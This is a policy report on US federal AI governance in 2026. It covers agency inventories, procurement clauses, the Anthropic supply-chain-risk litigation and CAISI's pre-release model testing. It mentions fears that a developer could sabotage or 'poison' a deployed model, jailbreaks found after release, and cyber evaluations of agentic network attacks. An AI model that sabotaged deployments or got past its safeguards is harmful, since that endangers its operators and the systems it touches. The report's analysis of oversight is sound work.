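The deadlines can be very short. On Tuesday, October 27, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* on an order to deal with flaws that attackers were already exploiting in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. An auditor can easily check whether an agency met such a deadline, but would find it much harder to check whether the Defense Department took "appropriate and expeditious action," which is all Trump's order required.

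Agencies do not always comply, even with binding requirements. *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* (Starks, 2026) reports that, according to government auditors, agencies have not taken mandated steps to secure "operational technology," the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. Hackers attacked this kind of technology at water utilities in the summer of 2026. A coalition has asked CISA for a directive specifically on operational technology.

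### How far agencies comply

Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses in the 2025 inventory, more than double the 1,757 in 2024, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase at 69 percent, using a higher baseline. Part of the increase comes from better reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it started listing research tools it had left out, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

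Agencies classified 445 of these uses, or about 12 percent, as high-impact. They seem to apply the definition very differently. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gave the label to 215 of its 367 uses, while the Department of Health and Human Services gave it to 2 of 447, according to *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally of OMB's data. The two departments do different work, but both deal extensively with health care, so their tools probably don't differ that much in importance.

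Agencies decided that another 110 uses were not high-impact, although OMB presumes they are. Many agencies reasoned that the AI was not a "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings called that definition "extremely narrow" in an interview with FedScoop. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, would ask instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test would be easier to apply, but it would cover many minor tools and add paperwork for them.

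OPM has encouraged the narrower reading. In August 2026 it advised that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026). OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening and hiring, so this advice again depends on treating the AI as less than a principal basis for a decision.

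Agencies give incomplete information about safeguards even for AI uses they accept are high-impact. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required risk information. The independent tally includes answers about appeals for 128 of all 445 high-impact uses. Agencies had an established appeal process for 16 of these, were still setting one up for 78, and considered appeals inapplicable to the other 34. The missing answers do not necessarily show neglect, because agencies did not have to answer for tools still in development or on trial, and they may have done the work without reporting it.

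Some agencies improved their records around the April 2026 deadline, and the figures above may not include all these changes. The VA filled in the required fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams, and moved four others back to development or retired them. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that an independent review was unfinished. Commerce (NIST's parent department), Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, and Transportation had posted no updates when FedScoop checked.

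The Defense Department, which is exempt from the public inventory, told GAO that it had 378 AI uses as of February 2026, according to GAO's October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the department's office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized positions.

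Staff shortages affect civilian agencies too. An Agriculture Department technology official said cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). This is a serious problem for M-25-21, which relies mainly on human review to protect people when an AI system makes a mistake.

The number of rules may also make compliance harder. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identified 94 AI-related requirements in laws, executive orders and guidance, but still found gaps. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommended that OMB give agencies more direction on privacy risks, but GAO can only recommend changes. OMB has more power because it oversees agencies' budgets. Even so, when it asked agencies in 2020 to list their legal powers to regulate AI, most failed to comply, according to the Center for American Progress'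 *The White House*.

The SBA shows that an agency can treat a legal duty as optional in practice. It published none of the legally required inventories from 2021 through 2024, and its first, published in March 2026, listed seven uses, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*.

### Whether private firms follow federal practice

Supporters of federal standards often argue that companies will adopt them without being forced to. The best precedent is the Advanced Encryption Standard, which NIST approved for federal use in 2001. Companies around the world now use it to protect payments, phones and web traffic. It was free, and engineers could test whether a product used it correctly. Companies also had a commercial reason to adopt it, because two devices can exchange encrypted data only if they use the same method.

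Federal AI practices have few of these advantages. Writing an impact assessment does not make a bank more compatible with other banks, and outsiders would struggle to judge the assessment's quality. Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says* argues that M-25-21's practices are concrete enough for private companies to adopt. That prediction is plausible, but it is not evidence that companies have adopted them.

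A Texas law on AI, in force since January 2026, offers a defense to companies that discover a violation themselves and substantially comply with NIST's risk framework for generative AI. A voluntary federal document can therefore affect a company's liability without any action by Congress. The law gives companies a reason to document their compliance, but not necessarily to make their systems safer.

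Federal purchasing could also spread these practices, since contractors were involved in 72 percent of the deployed uses for which Brookings had information. A vendor required to help one agency test a medical tool may well offer the same tests to hospitals. But agencies can test a model without access to its code or data by sending it questions, so vendors do not have to provide that access unless the contract requires it.

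Companies that make frontier models face even less pressure. More than three quarters of the largest agencies have given at least 10,000 employees access to a major chatbot, an OMB official said at an event covered by FedScoop. Most of this use is everyday office work, which agencies can report collectively without answering questions about safeguards. A developer can therefore sell chatbots to much of the federal government without M-25-21's minimum practices applying to those chatbots.

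## Using government purchasing to set terms for developers

OMB can tell agencies how to use AI, but its guidance binds developers only through the contracts they sign. No general federal law requires a company to explain how it trained its chatbot or to keep a customer's data out of its next model. An agency can require both in a contract, and a company that wants the sale has to accept those terms.

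Contract terms can also reach companies that never deal with the government. Suppose the housing agency buys a fraud-detection tool from a small software firm that built it on a large developer's model. If the contract has a "flow-down" clause, the firm must get the developer to accept the same terms or find another model. A supplier that breaks the terms can lose the contract. If it lied about complying, the government can sue under the False Claims Act for three times its losses.

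### What the Procurement Act allows

The President's power over purchasing comes mainly from the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, usually called the Procurement Act. Its stated aim is an economical and efficient system of federal purchasing, and any condition the President sets must be connected to that aim.

Courts have disagreed about how close the connection must be. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, let President Carter require large contractors to follow wage and price guidelines, because lower prices would save the government money. In 1996 the same court struck down President Clinton's order against contractors that permanently replaced striking workers, because it conflicted with federal labor law. President Biden's 2021 vaccination requirement for contractors' employees lost in three appeals courts. A fourth upheld it,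 but later withdrew its ruling because Biden had ended the requirement.

Conditions on the product are easier to defend than conditions on the rest of the supplier's business. A requirement that a model resist hackers fits the act well because a hacked model works badly. An order that contractors stop training models above a certain size, even models for private customers, would look much more like the vaccination requirement.

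The First Amendment also limits how the government can use its contracts. The Supreme Court held in 1996 that officials generally can't end a contract in retaliation for the contractor's speech on public issues, although courts weigh the contractor's right to speak against the government's needs as a buyer.

### From the "unbiased AI" order to a contract

On July 23, 2025, the day the White House published its AI Action Plan, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two principles for the large language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's main example of ideological dogma is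 diversity, equity and inclusion.

Trump could not impose these principles on developers directly, so he told OMB to write guidance within 120 days and told agencies to put the principles into their contracts. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor violated the principles and did not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the vendor must pay for removing the model.

OMB director Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, issued on December 11, three weeks late. Vendors have to measure political bias in their models and disclose the results, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to revise their purchasing policies. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*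 lists some exemptions, including models under free open-source licenses and models that a contractor uses only for its own administration.

The contract makes compliance a condition of eligibility and payment, according to *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying AI*, a blog post by Fiddler AI, which sells AI monitoring software. That gives the clause more force than its vague wording suggests, because the False Claims Act covers false statements that are material to payment.

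The requirement is much weaker as a test of the model. Hickok (2026) criticized OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts little scrutiny. There is no agreed measure of political neutrality, so a developer can choose a test that its model passes. But OMB had a reason to rely on disclosure, because officials who judged individual answers about abortion or immigration would probably apply their own politics and invite lawsuits over free speech. The order will probably increase paperwork about bias more than it changes the models.

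### Bulk deals and "any lawful use"

OMB's general rules for buying AI are in memorandum M-25-22, which the White House (2025) announced in April together with M-25-21. Agencies must avoid depending on a single vendor, for example by ensuring they can move their data elsewhere. Vendors may not train commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. OMB also told agencies to favor AI made in the United States.

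Many agencies buy AI through the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for the whole government, instead of negotiating with developers themselves. In August 2025 GSA announced deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, which each offered their chatbots for $1 per agency for a year, and Google soon offered Gemini for 47 cents. These prices gave the government almost no financial leverage over the developers, which presumably hoped that federal employees would come to rely on their products.

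GSA then proposed a standard contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6, 2026, and gave companies two weeks to comment. The clause would have overridden a seller's own commercial terms, including terms the government had already accepted, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). It would also have let the government use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose" while the contract lasted. A developer's usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with a model, would have done little to restrict federal agencies.

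Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA's June revision of the clause pulled back from this license, protected trade secrets and capped what a vendor would pay for removing its model. Agencies would also have to give a vendor written notice and a chance to fix a violation before ending a contract for cause. But *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the revised duties would bind developers and service providers far down the supply chain that are not parties to the main contract.

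The Defense Department went further than GSA. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed it to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract to buy AI services. Anthropic already had contracts that prohibited some lawful uses.

### Anthropic's refusal

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Defense Department then gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Lin also wrote that, throughout this period, Anthropic's terms prohibited the department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

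In the fall of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses on a new military AI platform. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

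On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it did not, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk" or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Defense Department and some others to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and wrote that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic." OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours.

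The formal letters, dated March 3, made Anthropic the first American company to be designated a supply chain risk, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The State Department, the Treasury and other civilian agencies were already ending their use of Claude, and the Defense Department gave its offices 180 days to remove it. Over 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about working with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, whose work is unrelated to weapons.

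### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | A 2010 law on defense procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
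| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | March 26, 2026: blocked the government's actions | April 8, 2026: refused to pause the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27, 2026: unlawful | September 25, 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, the government defended the designation mainly with a four-page memo by Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it had no access to Claude once the model was running on the department's systems, and that the department tested each new version before using it. The government did not dispute this evidence but argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

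Lin found nothing to support that fear except Anthropic's questions and its public criticism. On March 4, the day after the designation's date, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic a fair hearing and misused section 3252. She read that section as covering covert sabotage rather than open disagreement over contract terms. Hegseth had also failed to explain to Congress, as the statute requires, why milder measures would not work.

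The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on contractors doing other business with Anthropic. But Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had no authority to tell agencies to stop using its products, and Lin did not order anyone to buy Claude. The department can still choose another supplier through normal procedures.

The D.C. Circuit disagreed with Lin about how far courts should defer to the department. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, describes the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority held that section 4713 does not require bad intent, so Anthropic's reasons for its actions did not matter. It reasoned that to "manipulate" a product can simply mean to control it, and to "deny" its use can mean to decline to allow it. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson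 argued that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception, and that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce limits the department considers unreasonable.

The different wording of the two statutes explains some of this conflict, because "any person" is broader than "adversary." The wording does not explain the constitutional disagreement, since the D.C. Circuit found no constitutional violation in largely the same events.

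Henderson's objection is strong, because commercial software licenses routinely limit what customers may do. The government could answer that the Secretary must also find a threat to national security before excluding a company, so ordinary license terms alone would not justify exclusion. But if a court defers heavily to that finding, suppliers have little protection when the Secretary makes it carelessly or in anger.

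The two rulings leave Anthropic shut out of defense work but able to sell to civilian agencies. MeriTalk explained after the April decision that defense contractors could not use Claude on defense contracts. The Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* reported that Michael said in early September that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk. He was right despite Lin's ruling, because the section 4713 designation was still in force. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal her decision.

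On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to do so, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the split decision and the conflict with Lin's ruling also make a rehearing more likely.

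### How much the government's business is worth

The federal government is a small customer for frontier developers. Anthropic's agreement with the Defense Department was worth at most $100 million a year on average, about 0.7 percent of the roughly $14 billion in annualized revenue the company reported in February 2026. The department had made similar awards to Google, OpenAI and xAI. If it had spent the full $800 million for all four in one year, the total would still have been under 6 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue.

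Total federal spending on frontier models is hard to determine because much of it goes through cloud companies and other contractors. Larger budget figures can be misleading. For example, the Defense Department requested $13.4 billion for autonomy in fiscal year 2026, but most of that was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles.

Anthropic nevertheless told Lin that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." It had an interest in a high estimate, but the government offered no evidence against the figure. Most of the danger came from how other companies might respond. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, and Amazon and Google also supply Anthropic with computing power. If they had obeyed Hegseth's post literally, Anthropic might have struggled to run Claude for anyone. The government admitted it had no legal authority for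 this form of pressure, which was the most powerful.

Ordinary bargaining had some effect. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations, before Hegseth made any threat that appears in the court record. It refused to give up the last two for $100 million a year, or even when it faced losing billions. Federal business seems enough to change terms a developer cares about moderately, but not those it considers essential.

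### Rewarding security and demanding concessions

Supporters of purchasing conditions can point to existing security reviews. Before Claude could handle sensitive government data, it had to pass the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program's checks on cloud services used by agencies. It qualified in June 2025 for the program's highest level for unclassified data. Agencies could likewise require independent tests for dangerous capabilities, prompt reports of serious failures and better protection of model weights against theft. A developer that had already done this work would have an advantage over cheaper rivals that had not.

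The benefit to the public depends on whether the developer also changes its ordinary products. Better protection for model weights would help everyone if the same weights serve all customers. But a developer can meet the government's demands in a special version and leave its other products unchanged. Anthropic built separate models for national security users, called Claude Gov, which had fewer restrictions than the public version and a monitoring system that could not intervene.

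Agencies can also have good reasons to want weaker safeguards, because a safeguard that makes sense for anonymous users can hinder government scientists who study dangerous diseases. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to make the model usable for them, without the CDC needing to make threats.

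The Defense Department's best argument is that elected leaders, unlike Amodei, answer to voters for how the military fights. Amodei himself agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses.

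This is a good reason to switch to another seller, which Amodei had offered to make easier, but not to punish the company. The department's fear of sabotage is also hard to believe, because news reports in April 2026 said that the NSA, which is part of the department, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the D.C. Circuit's decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, so the designation may influence companies that Hegseth has never mentioned.

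"Any lawful use" also protects the public only as well as the law does. Amodei worried that AI surveillance could assemble scattered information about Americans on a scale that legislators had not considered. Congress could write stricter limits that would bind every supplier and the department itself. Until it does, a contract is one of the few ways a developer can set such limits, but Hegseth's January instruction excludes them from the department's AI contracts.

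## Testing models before release under voluntary agreements

An agency can set terms for the models it buys, but no federal law requires a developer to let officials test a model before release. The government therefore needs the developer's agreement. Until mid-2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing office inside NIST, led this testing and published some of its results. Executive Order 14409 then gave the lead to other agencies, chiefly the NSA, and the White House has not published the terms of the new arrangement.

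### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Commerce created the office in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, shortly after President Biden signed his executive order on AI. In August 2024 the institute announced its first testing agreements, under which Anthropic and OpenAI would give NIST their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers.

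Lutnick renamed the office in June 2025. In a statement quoted in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security." The office kept testing models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), although its new name suggested a shift from safety to promoting the industry.

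On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with agreements to five. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

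NIST gave no budget or staff figures with that announcement. For fiscal year 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute, about six hours of Anthropic's revenue at the rate it reported in February 2026. The government depends on the companies for more than access to models. In July, Anthropic promised to supply staff and computing power, which could improve the tests because a developer's engineers know best how to get good results from its model. But testers who need a company's computers may find it harder to criticize that company.

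The office has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026, officials reportedly pushed out its new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST director Arvind Raman took over as acting head. A Commerce official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

The office changed its name again after Trump's renaming order in September. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the office's duties in much the same terms as before. The office makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons.

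### What happens in a test

The developer first gives the testers access to the model, often in a version with reduced or no safeguards. Officials want to know what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards. The public version may refuse to write code for a cyberattack, so testing it might measure its refusals instead of its abilities.

CAISI's staff do not work alone. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, which matters when the questions themselves would reveal secrets. (The Energy Department's laboratories have their own testing program for nuclear and other risks.)

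The testers then give the model tasks. For cybersecurity, these range from short problems, such as exploiting one known software flaw, to long attacks on a simulated company network. In a long test, the model works as an agent that runs commands and uses the results to choose the next one. Testers usually repeat each task several times because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

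A model that completes a task in testing can do it, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or more computing time. Safeguards are even harder to test. Amazon's researchers, for example, found their jailbreak in Fable only after its release. A few weeks of government testing can reveal dangerous abilities, but it can't show that nobody will get past the safeguards.

After testing, officials share their findings with the developer, which can fix problems before release. NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements." The results are confidential unless the government publishes them, and confidentiality also protects the developer's trade secrets. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems become a target for hackers if they hold sensitive details about many frontier models.

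### The published evaluations

CAISI can test a model with published weights without the developer's consent, because anyone can download and run it. Several of CAISI's most detailed public reports are therefore about Chinese models with published weights.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a joint study with Britain's AI Security Institute. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. The study came out on July 23, four days before that deadline.

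They used two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerability, tries to turn it into a working attack, and earns credit for partial progress. The other test, "The Last Ones," simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write.

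| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (the strongest earlier open-weight model) | Most cyber-capable models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Tasks ending with full control of code on the target | 0 of 41 | Not given in the summary | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | Not given in the summary | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

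Despite the clear gap, the single complete attack matters because it shows that soon anyone would be able to download a model that can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network by itself, once someone gives it a way in. With only one success in ten attempts, a standard statistical method puts the true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. Real networks are also harder targets than the simulation, which had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted route to the goal. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

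NIST's earlier *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* combined results from many benchmarks into one measure of ability and concluded that the Chinese model was about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. CAISI uses a statistical method in which a model's score depends on which tasks it solves and how hard they are. On the scale used for the Kimi K3 report, 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points higher solves it about 91 percent of the time (10 to 1).

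The DeepSeek study also compared the cost of V4 with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability, on seven benchmarks. DeepSeek was cheaper on five, and ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In September 2025, CAISI had concluded that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones on cost, performance and security, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Commerce has an interest in American models looking better, so the later finding on V4's price counts in favor of CAISI's honesty, though it does not rule out bias in the choice of benchmarks.

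### A pause in publication

On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials asking the administration to let CAISI publish its work where possible, though he accepted that the NSA had expertise the government needed (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He argued that other researchers build on CAISI's work and that companies use it to avoid unsafe Chinese models. In August, Khanna (2026), a House Democrat, also complained to the Commerce Department about unpublished results.

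Since the pause began, NIST has still posted assessments of Kimi K3 and of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. It has also published practices for handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring "uplift," which is how much more a person can do with AI than without it. Comments on the draft are open until February 22, 2027.

No report devoted to a new American model has appeared since June. Under the Biden administration, the British and American institutes had published a joint pre-release test of one. Secrecy has some justification, because a detailed account of what an unreleased model can attack might help criminals, and developers may share less if they expect publicity. However, a hospital choosing software can now read a government assessment of Kimi K3 but not of its latest American competitors.

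### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

In section 3 of the June order, Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until August 1, to create a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for testing. They had to consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department, through NIST's director. The order's text in the Federal Register does not mention CAISI.

The benchmark measures "advanced cyber capabilities," and a model that passes its threshold becomes a covered frontier model. Under this wording, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The NSA director makes the determination after consulting other officials, which could mean setting the threshold, applying it to a particular model, or both. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate," so a company has no right to see how its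 model scored.

The framework lets developers do three things.

- They can ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
- They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners." Officials must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property, and guard against hackers and leaks by insiders.
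- They can work with the government to choose those partners, so that companies that run critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses early.

The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which can come before the public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to banks and hospitals on October 1 and to everyone on October 20. The government could receive it on September 1, 49 days before the public does. Early access also helps the partners. A bank, for example, would have nearly three weeks to find and fix flaws in its own software before criminals could use the model to look for them.

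Trump also ruled out reading section 3 to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." This clause limits only what agencies can do under section 3, and a later section preserves the powers that other laws give them. Ten days later, Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic by letter. Commerce relied on export law, so the letter did not violate this clause, though it may have been unlawful for other reasons.

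Having the NSA lead evaluation has advantages, since few other organizations know as much about hacking or can compare a model's methods with secret intelligence. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that CAISI should lead instead, because NIST already houses the government's established testing work. Another reason for caution is that the NSA breaks into foreign computer systems, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking and for the vulnerabilities the model finds. This gives it more reason to keep those vulnerabilities secret than an agency without that mission would have.

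The Congressional Research Service identified further weaknesses before the framework was ready. Major developers could decline to take part, officials could define covered models too narrowly, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

### The framework of August 2026

On August 3, a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline" but would not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had revealed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the official gave no details about how the government would measure hacking ability or report the results.

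The next day, officials went through the framework with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. According to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet Yicai, participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, so the framework may have been less complete than described.

Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives the fullest account.

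- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models, and nothing in it restricts them once they are released.
- During the 30-day review, developers and officials would keep models in high-security environments, limit employees' access and log who uses them.
- Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in reviews, not a single office.
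- Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, not early versions.

Testing nearly finished models gives more accurate results, because further training can change what a model can do. But officials then find problems late, when the developer has already planned a launch and a delay is most disruptive.

Excluding open models is harder to defend. A developer can withdraw or repair a closed model after release, as Anthropic did with Fable, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. That makes testing before release more important for open models. The administration could reply that the strongest models are closed, so testing them gives several months' warning of what open models will be able to do. DeepSeek V4 provides some evidence for this, but tests of closed models would not help much with an open model that had unusually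 weak safeguards. On August 5, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were already considering extending the testing to open models.

Officials planned to share the text only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). They defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the document would change with the technology. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works." That distinction seems right, since publishing the test questions would help developers game the test, but publishing a deadline, a rule for choosing partners or a procedure for resolving disputes would not.

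Smaller companies object to the secrecy of the review framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favors stronger AI rules, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." According to Semafor, people in the industry worried that companies without a briefing would not volunteer for reviews without knowing what they would be agreeing to.

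The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it or whether it limited the sharing of models with foreign governments. By early December, no published version had surfaced, nor had any confirmation that officials had extended it to open models. Trump has since announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*. This may eventually give companies one office to deal with, whereas in August the National Cyber Director and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries were jointly in charge.

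### Is this licensing in practice?

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner makes the main case that the voluntary arrangement has become a form of licensing. He argues that the administration now sets the standards for frontier models, decides who gets them early and determines when the public can have them, and that these steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone. The Center is liberal and often criticizes Trump, but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, also told Semafor that officials were creating a "de facto licensing regime."

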